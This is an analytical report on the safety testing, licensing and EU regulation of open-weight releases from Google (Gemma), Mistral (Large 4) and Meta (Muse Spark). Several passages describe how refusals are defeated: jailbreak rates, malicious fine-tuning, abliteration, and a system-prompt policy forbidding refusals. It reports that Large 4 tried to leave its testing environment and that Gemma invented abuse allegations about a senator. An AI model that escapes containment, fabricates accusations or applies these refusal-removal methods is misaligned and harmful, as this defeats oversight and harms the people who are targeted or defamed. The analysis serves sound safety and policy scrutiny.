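In autumn 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website where developers can try models in a browser and get access to the API, but copies of the weights remained in use. On 31 October, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, alleging that Gemma had generated false claims of sexual misconduct against her. Google announced the removal a few hours later, according to Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*.

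When asked whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape, Gemma responded with a false story and links to fake news articles. At a Senate hearing, Blackburn also questioned a Google representative about articles Gemma had made up linking her and the activist Robby Starbuck to false child abuse allegations. Google replied that Gemma was not meant for consumers with factual questions, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

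The removal took away the public's easiest way to question Gemma on a Google website. Developers could still use the model through the API, and people could still download the weights. Those who already had the weights could keep using them.

Google could also have closed the API and removed the files from the pages it controlled. It chose which users to protect when it left both available. If Gemini had made the same false claim, Google could have corrected it for everyone.

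In a later letter, Google argued that such inventions, known as hallucinations, are unavoidable in all large language models, and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough to reduce the risk. Blackburn rejected both claims, according to *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), a statement from her office. Google has a point that all language models sometimes invent facts. Its second claim is weaker, because developers could build Gemma into public products, where a user could receive the same false answer.

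False claims about a senator are less dangerous than help with a weapon, and Google had no reason to treat them as an emergency. But Google would have the same options if the fault were more dangerous. The number of copies has also grown since then. In August 2026, Farabet and Lacombe announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Gemma had passed one billion downloads. Many of these are probably repeat or automated downloads, so Gemma likely has far fewer users, but even a small fraction of a billion copies would be far too many to recall.

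Five months after the withdrawal from AI Studio, Google DeepMind announced in its Gemma 4 launch post that the two largest models were available there. It also offered them for download on Hugging Face, Kaggle and Ollama.

### Do smaller models need lighter treatment?

Google could defend the difference in testing by pointing out that Gemma models are small. It writes in the technical report that it adopts safeguards "proportionate to potential risks". It could argue that Gemma 4 is very unlikely to have reached any Critical Capability Level because it is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which did not reach one. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with o3.

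The argument is plausible, especially for CBRN weapons, where even Gemini 3 Pro gave attackers little that was new. But it is about what a model can do, and a model's size is a poor predictor of that. The table compares the largest Gemma 3 model with the smallest and largest Gemma 4 models, using scores from the technical report.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
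| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 42.4% | 43.4% | 84.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 29.1% | 44.0% | 80.0% |
| Terminal Bench Hard, work in a command line | 4.0% | 3.0% | 36.0% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 110 | 633 | 2150 |

Gemma 4 31B has only about 15% more weights than Gemma 3 27B but scores twice as high on science questions. Gemma 4 E2B, which can run on a phone, roughly matches the much larger Gemma 3 27B on science questions and beats it at programming. Some of the improvement comes from a new mode in which Gemma 4 reasons before it answers. An exemption based on a fixed number of weights would therefore have covered a much more capable model after thirteen months.

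It is harder to say how far Gemma 4 was behind Gemini at release. In the technical report, Google compares Gemma 4 with earlier Gemma models and with other companies' models, but not with Gemini. On Arena in June 2026, Gemma 4 31B scored 1451 and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 1508. By the standard formula for these ratings, a difference of 57 points means that users would prefer the leader's answer about 58% of the time:

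1 / (1 + 10^(−57/400)) ≈ 0.58

That is a small gap, but Arena mostly measures which answers people like. On the Artificial Analysis index, which tests harder work, Gemma 4 31B is 56 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon came out almost seven months later, so this overstates the gap when Gemma 4 was released. The two results suggest that Gemma 4 is much closer to the best hosted models in conversation than in long, difficult tasks, which an attacker would need a model to handle for a large cyberattack.

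The defence is weakest in cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, had already reached Google's alert threshold in this area, and Google kept safeguards for its successors even though they remained below the critical level. Some of those safeguards, such as filters on users' requests, do not come with a downloaded Gemma model. If Gemma 4 31B is about as good at hacking as Gemini 2.5 Pro was, Google has released a model at the alert threshold without these protections. Gemma's score on Terminal Bench Hard is one reason to check, because the benchmark tests command-line work, which attackers also do.

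Gemini 2.5 models solved six of Google's twelve hard exercises. Google could run Gemma 4 31B on the same exercises, both as released and after hostile fine-tuning, and publish the results. A score well below six would support lighter treatment of Gemma much better than its number of weights does. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that fine-tuning might not add much cybersecurity ability, so the results could well favour Google.

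Many more people can run and retrain small Gemma models than could run and retrain a model like Gemini, even if Gemini's weights were public. In compressed form, Gemma 4 31B needs about 19 gigabytes of memory for its weights, and E2B needs less than one. In the technical report, Google commits to sharing Gemma models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh" the foreseeable risks. To judge those risks, Google has to consider how many attackers could use a model as well as how much it would help each one.

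## Mistral's mixed lineup and the European rules

Google publishes weights only for models much less capable than Gemini, whereas Mistral has published the weights of its largest model, Large 4, which it also hosts for paying customers. Mistral does not appear to have a public safety framework, so the clearest written rules for its models are the European Union's. The strictest of these apply to any model that counts as posing systemic risk, whatever its licence, and Large 4 probably falls into that category.

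### How the models have moved between licences

| Model | Released | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Large 2 (24.11) | November 2024 | research licence |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | no public download |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | modified MIT licence |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License |
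| Large 4, specialised cyber version | October 2026 | selected partners only |

Mistral loosened the licence terms for its large models, then tightened them. The encyclopedia article *Mistral AI* lists Large 2 under a research licence, which required businesses to get a separate agreement for commercial use. Mistral dropped that requirement for Large 3, which it released under Apache 2.0, but restricted some commercial uses again with Large 4.

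The medium-sized models have become more open. When Mistral launched Medium 3, it sold access to the model but did not publish the weights. In the same announcement, it hinted at a larger open model to come, as the programmer Willison (2025) noted. Mistral later published the weights of Medium 3.5, which it lists in the same family, under a modified form of the MIT licence, another standard open-source licence. It is unconfirmed whether Mistral reassessed the risks before the change.

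Large 4's licence is also a modified MIT licence. People may run the model, retrain it and pass on altered versions, according to Arab 48's *نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي أوروبي بتريليون معامل يدخل مرحلة الإتاحة المفتوحة* (2026). A company may use it internally or build it into a product with a specific function, but needs a separate agreement with Mistral to sell access to the model itself.

This condition protects Mistral's hosting business, and it could also help with safety. Mistral could refuse to license a careless host or require it to filter requests, whereas anyone may host gpt-oss without asking OpenAI. Whether Mistral's agreements include such terms is unconfirmed, and they would not affect someone who runs the model privately.

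Mistral can retire the hosted version of a model whose weights are public. It deprecated hosted Large 3 on 31 October 2026 and named Large 4 as the replacement, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025). People who have downloaded Large 3 can keep using it under Apache 2.0.

### The release of Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026. In its launch announcement, it promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* and Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions* both gave 27 October as the date for the weights. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, they appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, within Mistral's deadline. The reason for the two-day difference is unconfirmed.

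The preview gave Mistral time to test the model while it still controlled access. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow after security tests. Governments and corporate users tried the model, and Mistral said in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* that their testing had helped improve the model's performance. Mistral also planned to give cybersecurity experts and public authorities a version with fewer safety restrictions before the public release.

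Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He said Mistral had expected this and had been able to prevent it, Cybernews reported. Anyone who downloads the model and runs it as an agent, with access to tools and a network, has to contain it themselves.

During the preview, Mistral promised to publish details of its safety tests. It released Large 4 on 29 October with an announcement and a model card. In its risk assessment, Mistral acknowledged that the model could help some users carry out real cyberattacks and said it was adjusting the safeguards in response. It also reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, which it called the highest rate measured for an open model. As news.at points out, all these test results come from Mistral.

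As with Meta's refusal standard, a 96.6% refusal rate is less reassuring when an attacker runs a private copy. If each rephrased request had an independent 3.4% chance of success, the attacker would have about an even chance of getting an answer within twenty attempts. Mistral does not appear to have published a malicious fine-tuning test of Large 4 like OpenAI's for gpt-oss. It is also unconfirmed whether Mistral published results for biological or chemical weapons.

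### Refusals and cyber defence

Mistral promotes Large 4 for doing security work that other models refuse. The company says the model solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Mistral argues that such refusals can stop defenders from proving that a flaw is real.

Artificial Analysis tested the preview and found a similar pattern, as Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports:

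| Model | Cyber Index | CWE-Bench-AA | DeepsecBench-AA | CyberGym-E2E-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open weights) | 56 | 63% | 26% | 79% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 50 | 51% | 16% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra (declined some tasks) | 33 | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (declined some tasks) | 29 | 58% | 27% | 1% |

Large 4 beat Astra overall because Astra scored 0% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, though Astra did better on the other two tests. These scores therefore measure what users can get from each model under its usual safeguards, and Astra's total probably understates its capability.

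Mistral could also use the results to make a marginal-risk argument. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was already available to download and had a higher overall score, so Large 4 may have added little to what attackers could do. However, Large 4 scored three points higher on CyberGym-E2E-AA. It is unconfirmed whether Mistral relied on the comparison with MiMo-V2.6-Pro when it decided to publish.

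Even so, Mistral reserves a specialised version of the model, with broader abilities in penetration testing and analysing software flaws, for selected partners such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense. Mistral vets these partners and requires them by contract to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to examine, according to Arab 48. OpenAI's Daybreak programme works similarly. But Mistral's vetting may keep out fewer determined attackers, because they can download the ordinary version and train it to be more permissive. How close they could get to the partners' version is unknown.

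### What Mistral provides as a service

Customers who use Mistral's servers need an account with accurate details and a valid payment method. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require them to follow a usage policy and allow Mistral to monitor them by automated means. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* allows the company to suspend or close an account and report a user to the authorities. Since March 2026, API customers have also been able to set their own guardrails for a conversation or an agent.

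Some companies run Mistral's products on their own machines under a contract, which gives them obligations that an anonymous downloader does not have. Mistral can audit them once a year, and they must tell it immediately if they suspect unauthorised access to the weights. If an audit finds unauthorised copies, Mistral can order the customer to destroy them. These terms are useful for models that Mistral keeps private, but they offer little protection once anyone can download the same weights.

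Mistral asks much less of people who download a public model. It states in the Medium 3.5 model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, that "downstream deployers bear primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls". It supplies Large 4 without warranties and leaves users to judge whether the model suits their purpose. They can add Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that Mistral introduced in August 2026 to detect unsafe text and images.

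### The European duties

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, since 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, a developer must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
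- publish a summary of the content used for training

Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use. People can then examine much of the model. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, because outsiders cannot work out from the weights what data the developer trained on.

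Apache 2.0 is the kind of licence the exemption is meant to cover. Large 4's licence probably does not qualify, even though the model is open-weight, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses.

Mistral does not seem to claim that treatment even for Large 3. Its terms separate ordinary general-purpose models from open-source ones and from those with systemic risk, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0* puts Large 3 in the ordinary class despite its Apache licence. The same page offers a documentation file, so Mistral may have chosen to meet the full duties. *Mistral Medium 3.0* also puts Medium 3.5 in the ordinary class.

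Mistral has disclosed little about its training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records no information about the data used for the model's initial training or fine-tuning. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero for explaining how it acquires data, and quotes its statement that "we do not communicate on our training datasets". The Act requires a public summary for every general-purpose model, so Mistral cannot keep to that position entirely. It is unclear whether the documentation file for Large 3 contains such a summary.

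### Does Large 4 pose systemic risk?

An open-source model loses its exemptions if it poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the figure in Meta's framework. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk.

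Mistral's documents do not state how it classifies Large 4, according to news.at. Press reports give enough detail for a rough estimate of the computing involved. Clubic reports that training took two months on about 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and Arab 48 gives the number as 3,800. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If Mistral achieved 40% of that speed, which is an assumption, the total would be:

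3,800 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is twice the threshold. The total would fall below it if the chips averaged less than about a fifth of their top speed.

A second method gives a less certain answer. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token. Large 4 uses about 52 billion of its trillion weights at a time, so it would reach the threshold after about 32 trillion tokens. Developers of other large open-weight models have reported training on both more and fewer tokens than that. Large 4 is therefore probably over the threshold, but perhaps not by much. Reinforcement learning also counts towards the computation total, and Mistral was still doing it when the preview opened.

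If the model does pose systemic risk, Article 55 gives Mistral four more duties, whatever the model's licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises them as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against digital and physical intrusion.

| Duty | Open-source licence, no systemic risk | Other terms, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
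|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | no | yes | yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | no | yes | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | no | no | yes |

### The Code of Practice and the missing framework

The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to show developers how to meet these duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk. Companies that sign can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that demonstrate compliance another way, according to CSET. Mistral signed that month, according to the *Mistral AI* entry in the directory Europe Alternatives. OpenAI and Google also signed, but Meta declined.

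ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the Code's safety chapter requires a signatory to write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* lists four risks the framework must cover by default: CBRN weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories therefore have less freedom than OpenAI, Google and Meta had when they chose the risks in their own frameworks.

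If Large 4 poses systemic risk, Mistral should therefore have a framework. It may have kept its promise even though no framework is public, because signatories give the full document to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral may have a detailed framework that only regulators have seen, or it may think Large 4 does not require one. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot check what result would have led Mistral to keep the weights private.

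### Meeting the duties after a download

Mistral can document Large 4, keep a copyright policy and summarise the training content as easily when it releases the weights as when it offers the model through an API. It can also evaluate the model before release.

Reducing the risk is harder. The Code requires safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, with allowance for how the developer releases the model. Mistral can meet part of this requirement for its hosted version with filters and monitoring. For the downloadable version, it has to rely on safeguards in the weights or show that the risk is acceptable even if someone removes them. The Code lists delaying the public download as an example of a safeguard, and Mistral did this for 23 days with Large 4.

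Incident reporting depends on someone telling Mistral what happened. Mistral's terms give customers 48 hours to report a serious incident involving a systemic-risk model and require them to help Mistral assess and reduce the risks. Mistral can withdraw the model if it judges a risk unacceptable. Someone who downloads Large 4 from Hugging Face has not agreed to those terms. Mistral might still hear about an attack from a victim, a researcher or the press, and it would then have to report it. But it has no logs from private copies, and attackers will not report themselves, so Mistral could comply with its reporting duty and still miss most of the misuse.

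Under the Code, a developer must protect a model's weights only until it makes them available for download or securely deletes them. This duty never applies to models less capable than one already available for download. OpenAI's framework has no such end point, which makes it hard to reconcile with publishing a model at High. The European approach is more practical, but it makes the decision to publish more important.

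The rules also leave a gap when other people modify the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. So a person could publish an uncensored Large 4 without having to evaluate it or report incidents under these rules, though other laws would still apply to any crime they committed or helped with.

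Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A withdrawal order would stop nearly all use of a hosted model. It could make Mistral close the API for Large 4 and take down the model's files, but downloaded copies would still work. Stock told CNA that once the model is out, "it’s impossible to contain access". He also sees a benefit in this, because nobody can cut users off.

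The Commission therefore had the most influence over Large 4 between 6 and 29 October. Offering a model through an API counts as placing it on the market, so Mistral's duties applied throughout the preview. A Commission order in those weeks could have kept the weights private. Mistral says the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing both open and closed models to understand their cyber abilities. It is unconfirmed whether ENISA or the Commission examined Large 4 before the download became available.

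## Meta's Muse Spark, first closed and then opened

Meta launched Muse Spark as a hosted model in April 2026 and published the weights of a later version, Muse Spark Open, in October. In April, Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and some of the safeguards that lowered the rating work only on Meta's servers. Meta gave the open version extra safety training, but it is unconfirmed whether Meta tested that training against an attacker who retrains the model, or what risk rating it gave the open version.

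Meta updated the model between the hosted and open releases, so the two versions differ. They are still much closer to each other than gpt-oss is to GPT-6 Astra or Gemma is to Gemini. Meta also published detailed tests of the hosted version before it released any weights.

### The argument for Code World Model

In 2025 Meta released the weights of Code World Model, a research model for programming, along with a preparedness report. Meta tested the model for dangerous abilities, found it weaker than other open-weight models, and concluded that it could safely publish the weights. Meta had done less for Llama 4, whose model card gave no results for chemical or biological weapons.

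The conclusion is based on marginal risk. Tests that support such an argument can be fairly crude because they only have to rank the models correctly, not measure how dangerous each one is.

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of the tests because it assumed that a person who wanted to misuse the model would probably not be an expert in developing language models. OpenAI had assumed the opposite when it tested gpt-oss. The main criticism of Meta's assumption is that a single expert can remove the refusals or train the model on dangerous material, then publish the new weights for people who could not have done the work themselves.

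The omission may not have changed the result. Models rarely refuse most of the questions Meta used, because many are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Removing refusals would therefore hardly have raised the scores. Attackers can also retrain the other open-weight models. But the ranking holds after retraining only if all the models improve by about the same amount, and Meta did not check whether they do.

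Meta had also underestimated models before. After models scored low on CyberSecEval 2, an earlier set of cybersecurity tests, Meta concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence for the time being. When other researchers repeated the tests but let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

### What Meta found in April 2026

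Muse Spark was Meta's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. It was also far more capable than its predecessors, scoring 52 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, while Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 at its launch a year earlier. Because access and capability changed at the same time, it is hard to say which led Meta to test more thoroughly.

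Meta published its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the launch. It runs to more than 150 pages. Meta words its main finding on chemical and biological weapons in several ways. It writes in the summary that the model "likely" reaches high risk before safeguards, but elsewhere makes the weaker claim that it could not rule this out. Meta treated the model as high risk.

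Part of the evidence came from tests of ordinary laboratory skills. Muse Spark scored well above human experts on troubleshooting in molecular biology and virology. It also correctly answered 87.3% of the ProtocolQA questions it attempted. This result can't be compared with the 28.2% that the retrained gpt-oss scored, because Muse Spark's questions were multiple-choice and OpenAI's version was open-ended.

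Such skills have many harmless uses, so Meta worked with the company Faculty on 44 further tasks. Each covers a step that would normally prevent someone from making or using a chemical or biological weapon, such as purifying a substance or planning an attack without being noticed. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points on average and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70%.

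Meta ran the tasks on a version of Muse Spark without refusal training and on three open-weight models that it did not name. The table shows how many tasks each model completed at the "possibly enabling" level or above.

| Tasks | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
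| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

(Model C has fewer tasks because Meta excluded those it refused.)

In April, Meta judged Muse Spark by what the model could do, regardless of what else was available. It could have reused its reasoning for Code World Model and argued that publishing Muse Spark would add little, because anyone could already download model A, which completed 29 of the 44 tasks to Muse Spark's 30.

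The comparison is rough. Model A marked all the answers, including its own, which may have favoured it. The marking schemes listed critical mistakes that would ruin an attempt, but the experts disagreed about how to define them, so Meta left them out of the scores, which could make the models look more dangerous than they are. But none of the models had tools or internet access, and Meta expects they would have done significantly better with them.

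Meta rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk "moderate or lower". The model solved about 70% of isolated exercises but completed none of ten attacks that required combining several steps across a network.

### The safeguards on the hosted model

Meta credits Muse Spark's refusals to filtering of the training data, safety training and guardrails in the product. It also says that it detects and deters people who keep trying to misuse the model, and monitors users' behaviour over long periods. With these measures in place at launch, Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model in its Meta AI assistant.

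Meta AI refused harmful requests at rates well above the minimums in Meta's framework, which are 80% for plain requests and 40% for disguised ones. It refused 98.0% of the 501 prompts in BioTIER, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.2% for the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Meta AI also refused 99.4% of requests about chemical weapons. When Meta added one of five fixed jailbreaks to the BioTIER prompts, Meta AI still refused at least 92.6% of them.

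These figures describe Meta AI as a whole, including the parts that run on Meta's servers. A downloaded model would have to refuse without those parts. Muse Spark alone did worse against an automated attacker that changed its approach over several messages. In a test covering many kinds of forbidden content, the attacker succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6.

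Meta published cybersecurity results for the same model with and without the hosted product's protections. Instant is Meta AI's default mode, and Thinking mode reasons for longer.

| Result | Muse Spark alone | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that obtained help with cyber misuse | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions refused | 11.0% | 30.3% (Instant), 17.6% (Thinking) |
| Harmless cybersecurity tasks for agents refused | 4.3% | 34.7% (Instant), 27.2% (Thinking) |

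The extra protections stopped few additional attacks and turned away many more legitimate users. Most of the resistance to attacks came from the model itself, so a downloaded copy would have it too. The results don't cover monitoring and account bans, which work over a longer time. They also provide little evidence about chemistry and biology, where Meta reports refusals for the system as a whole.

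Meta excluded malicious fine-tuning again, this time because users had no access to the weights. That is a sound reason for a hosted model, and a much better one than Meta gave for Code World Model. It also means the April results cannot justify an open release. Meta promised further reports if it released the model in a substantially different setting or in versions with different risks.

In the April tests, Meta also did not fully assess whether Muse Spark could help a well-funded group develop a new kind of biological weapon. It thought the risk might be similar, but postponed the assessment until a future form of release made it necessary. Meta considered computational biology skills most relevant where people can connect the model directly to specialist software, which anyone who downloads the weights can do.

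### A more capable model in July

Meta kept publishing reports as it extended access. In June it published an assessment of Contemplating, a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. The report covered only the tests most relevant to that mode. On 9 July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again rated the model as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta could also no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity. The table shows some of the changes since version 1.0.

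| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of dangerous human pathogens | 55.7% | 61.9% |
| Altering DNA sequences to get past screening by suppliers | 54.1% | 63.2% |
| Cybench, security exercises solved at the first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| CyberGym, real software flaws | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| StrongREJECT v2, jailbreaks that worked | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan, prompt injections that worked | 6.1% | 0.3% |
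| Harmful actions in staged tests of misalignment | 47.7% | 1.1% |

(In April, Meta had given 44.6% for version 1.0 on StrongREJECT v2, so it seems to have changed the test or the scoring.)

The model had become both more dangerous if misused and better at refusing. Meta switched off all protections outside the model in the tests with agents, so the improvement in those tests comes from the weights. Meta adapted its safeguards to the API and again found that they reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

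Meta centred the July assessment on the API because developers who use it have more freedom than people who use Meta AI. It treated the API's additional risk as the upper limit for any of its products. The July rating doesn't extend to an open release, because someone with the weights can also retrain the model and use it unobserved.

### Why Meta withheld the weights and then released some

In April, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company had "plans to open-source future versions", The Decoder reported. It is unconfirmed whether Meta kept version 1.0 closed because of its high-risk rating. The rating would have been reason enough, because Meta's framework requires an open model's safeguards to withstand further training by an attacker.

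In October, Wang gave security and performance as more general reasons why Meta usually does not open-source its most advanced technology, according to TechCentral.ie, which cites Bloomberg. "Security" could refer to misuse or to rivals copying the technology.

By then Meta had already changed course on smaller models. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Whether Meta tested Glimmer for severe risks is unconfirmed.

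The larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October, about nine weeks after the promise. It builds on version 1.2 and uses 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token, Arab 48 reports. Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder models closed.

Muse Spark Open's licence is stricter than Glimmer's. Developers may run the model, fine-tune it and distil smaller models from it. A business that, with its affiliates, has earned more than $20 million in the past year must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before it offers the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Meta could use those agreements to require filters or monitoring from large hosts, but whether it does is unconfirmed. Smaller hosts need no such agreement.

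### What is known about the open version

It is unconfirmed whether Meta has published an evaluation report or model card with safety results for Muse Spark Open, or an evaluation report for version 1.2. Under Meta's framework there should be one, because the model moved from closed to open release and almost certainly matches the version that Meta found dangerous without safeguards.

Meta gave the model extra safety training before publishing it. According to a PyTorch blog post described in The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*, the training was meant to make the open version harder to misuse without guardrails around it. Arab 48, citing SiliconANGLE, gives a similar account. TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* reports that Meta also said it had built strong safeguards into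 the model. None of these accounts includes a refusal rate or explains what the training consisted of.

The rest of what a reader would need is also unconfirmed:

- whether Meta removed any hazardous knowledge from the model, beyond the filtering it had already done in April
- whether it trained the model to be dangerous, as its framework requires before an open release, and how the model then scored
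- which risk level it assigned to the model, before and after safeguards
- whether it carried out the postponed assessment of new biological weapons

For the extra safety training, Meta might have trained the model on more examples of requests to refuse. This would help against jailbreaks, but an attacker could probably undo it, and might not need to retrain the model to do so, because some methods edit the weights directly to suppress refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes this technique, known as abliteration, as a particular weakness of open models. Alternatively, Meta might have used a method that makes the model hard to retrain for dangerous tasks. That would be a more important safeguard, but outsiders would need the test results to know whether it worked.

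In April, to get useful answers to the 44 weapons tasks, Meta's researchers added a new safety policy to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The policy forbade refusals, and it reduced them to a manageable level in most of the models, with no apparent loss of quality. The version of Muse Spark they tested had not had refusal training, so the method might fail on the public version. But anyone who runs Muse Spark Open at home can write its system prompt, and could check in a few minutes whether the method works.

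Muse Spark Open accepts images, audio and video as well as text, so Meta cannot reassure people that the model handles only text, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The model's size offers some protection. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up about 408 gigabytes, so few people can run it on hardware they already own, and retraining it normally takes more memory than running it. However, a group can rent the machines for a short time, and only one group has to publish the retrained model.

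### Better safeguards or a lower standard

In April and July, Meta called the model high risk before safeguards, and in October it published the weights of a successor. The new safety training may have made the release safe, or Meta may have accepted a risk in October that it would not have accepted in April.

The accounts of the extra training support the first explanation, and so does Meta's record. Between April and July, Meta greatly improved the model's resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, and much of that gain was in the weights. It then had more than three months to prepare the open version. Meta also still keeps its strongest models closed, so it has not entirely abandoned its caution.

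But the published improvements concern attackers who write clever requests, and don't show what happens when someone changes the weights. In April, filtering the training data had not been enough to bring the model below high risk. The first explanation is right only if, by October, Meta had removed much more of the dangerous knowledge or found safeguards that survive retraining, which OpenAI had said a year earlier developers still needed to look for. Meta may have done one or the other, but it would then have had good reason to publish the results.

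The second explanation fits the sequence of releases better. Muse Spark became more capable between April and July, and Meta added cybersecurity to the areas where it could not rule out high risk. Muse Spark was Meta's most advanced model in April, but by October Muse Wonder had replaced it. Wang's rule of keeping the most advanced technology closed depends on a model's rank within the company. A company that follows this rule will eventually publish models of any capability, as long as it keeps a better one closed.

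Rival models had also improved. Arab 48, citing Meta's own figures, reports that Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 85. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* reports that GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 also beat Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Meta could have returned to the reasoning it used for Code World Model and concluded that the release would add little risk. That might be true, though programming scores are weak evidence about biology. It would still be a change of standard, because in April Meta had not excused Muse Spark on the grounds that model A was nearly as capable.

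If Meta's standard did change between the two releases, Meta applied the same written rules differently. Version 2 of its framework came out the day before Muse Spark launched and was still current when Meta opened the weights. That version allows Meta to release a high-risk model if it has enough safeguards.

On the public evidence, a change of standard is only somewhat more likely, because the main evidence against it would be test results that Meta may not have published. Meta could settle this by running the 44 weapons tasks on Muse Spark Open after trying to remove its refusals and retrain it. If the model completed far fewer than the 30 tasks that Muse Spark completed in April, the new safeguards would explain the difference. If it completed about 30, Meta would have published a model that it had recently considered too dangerous to offer without safeguards.

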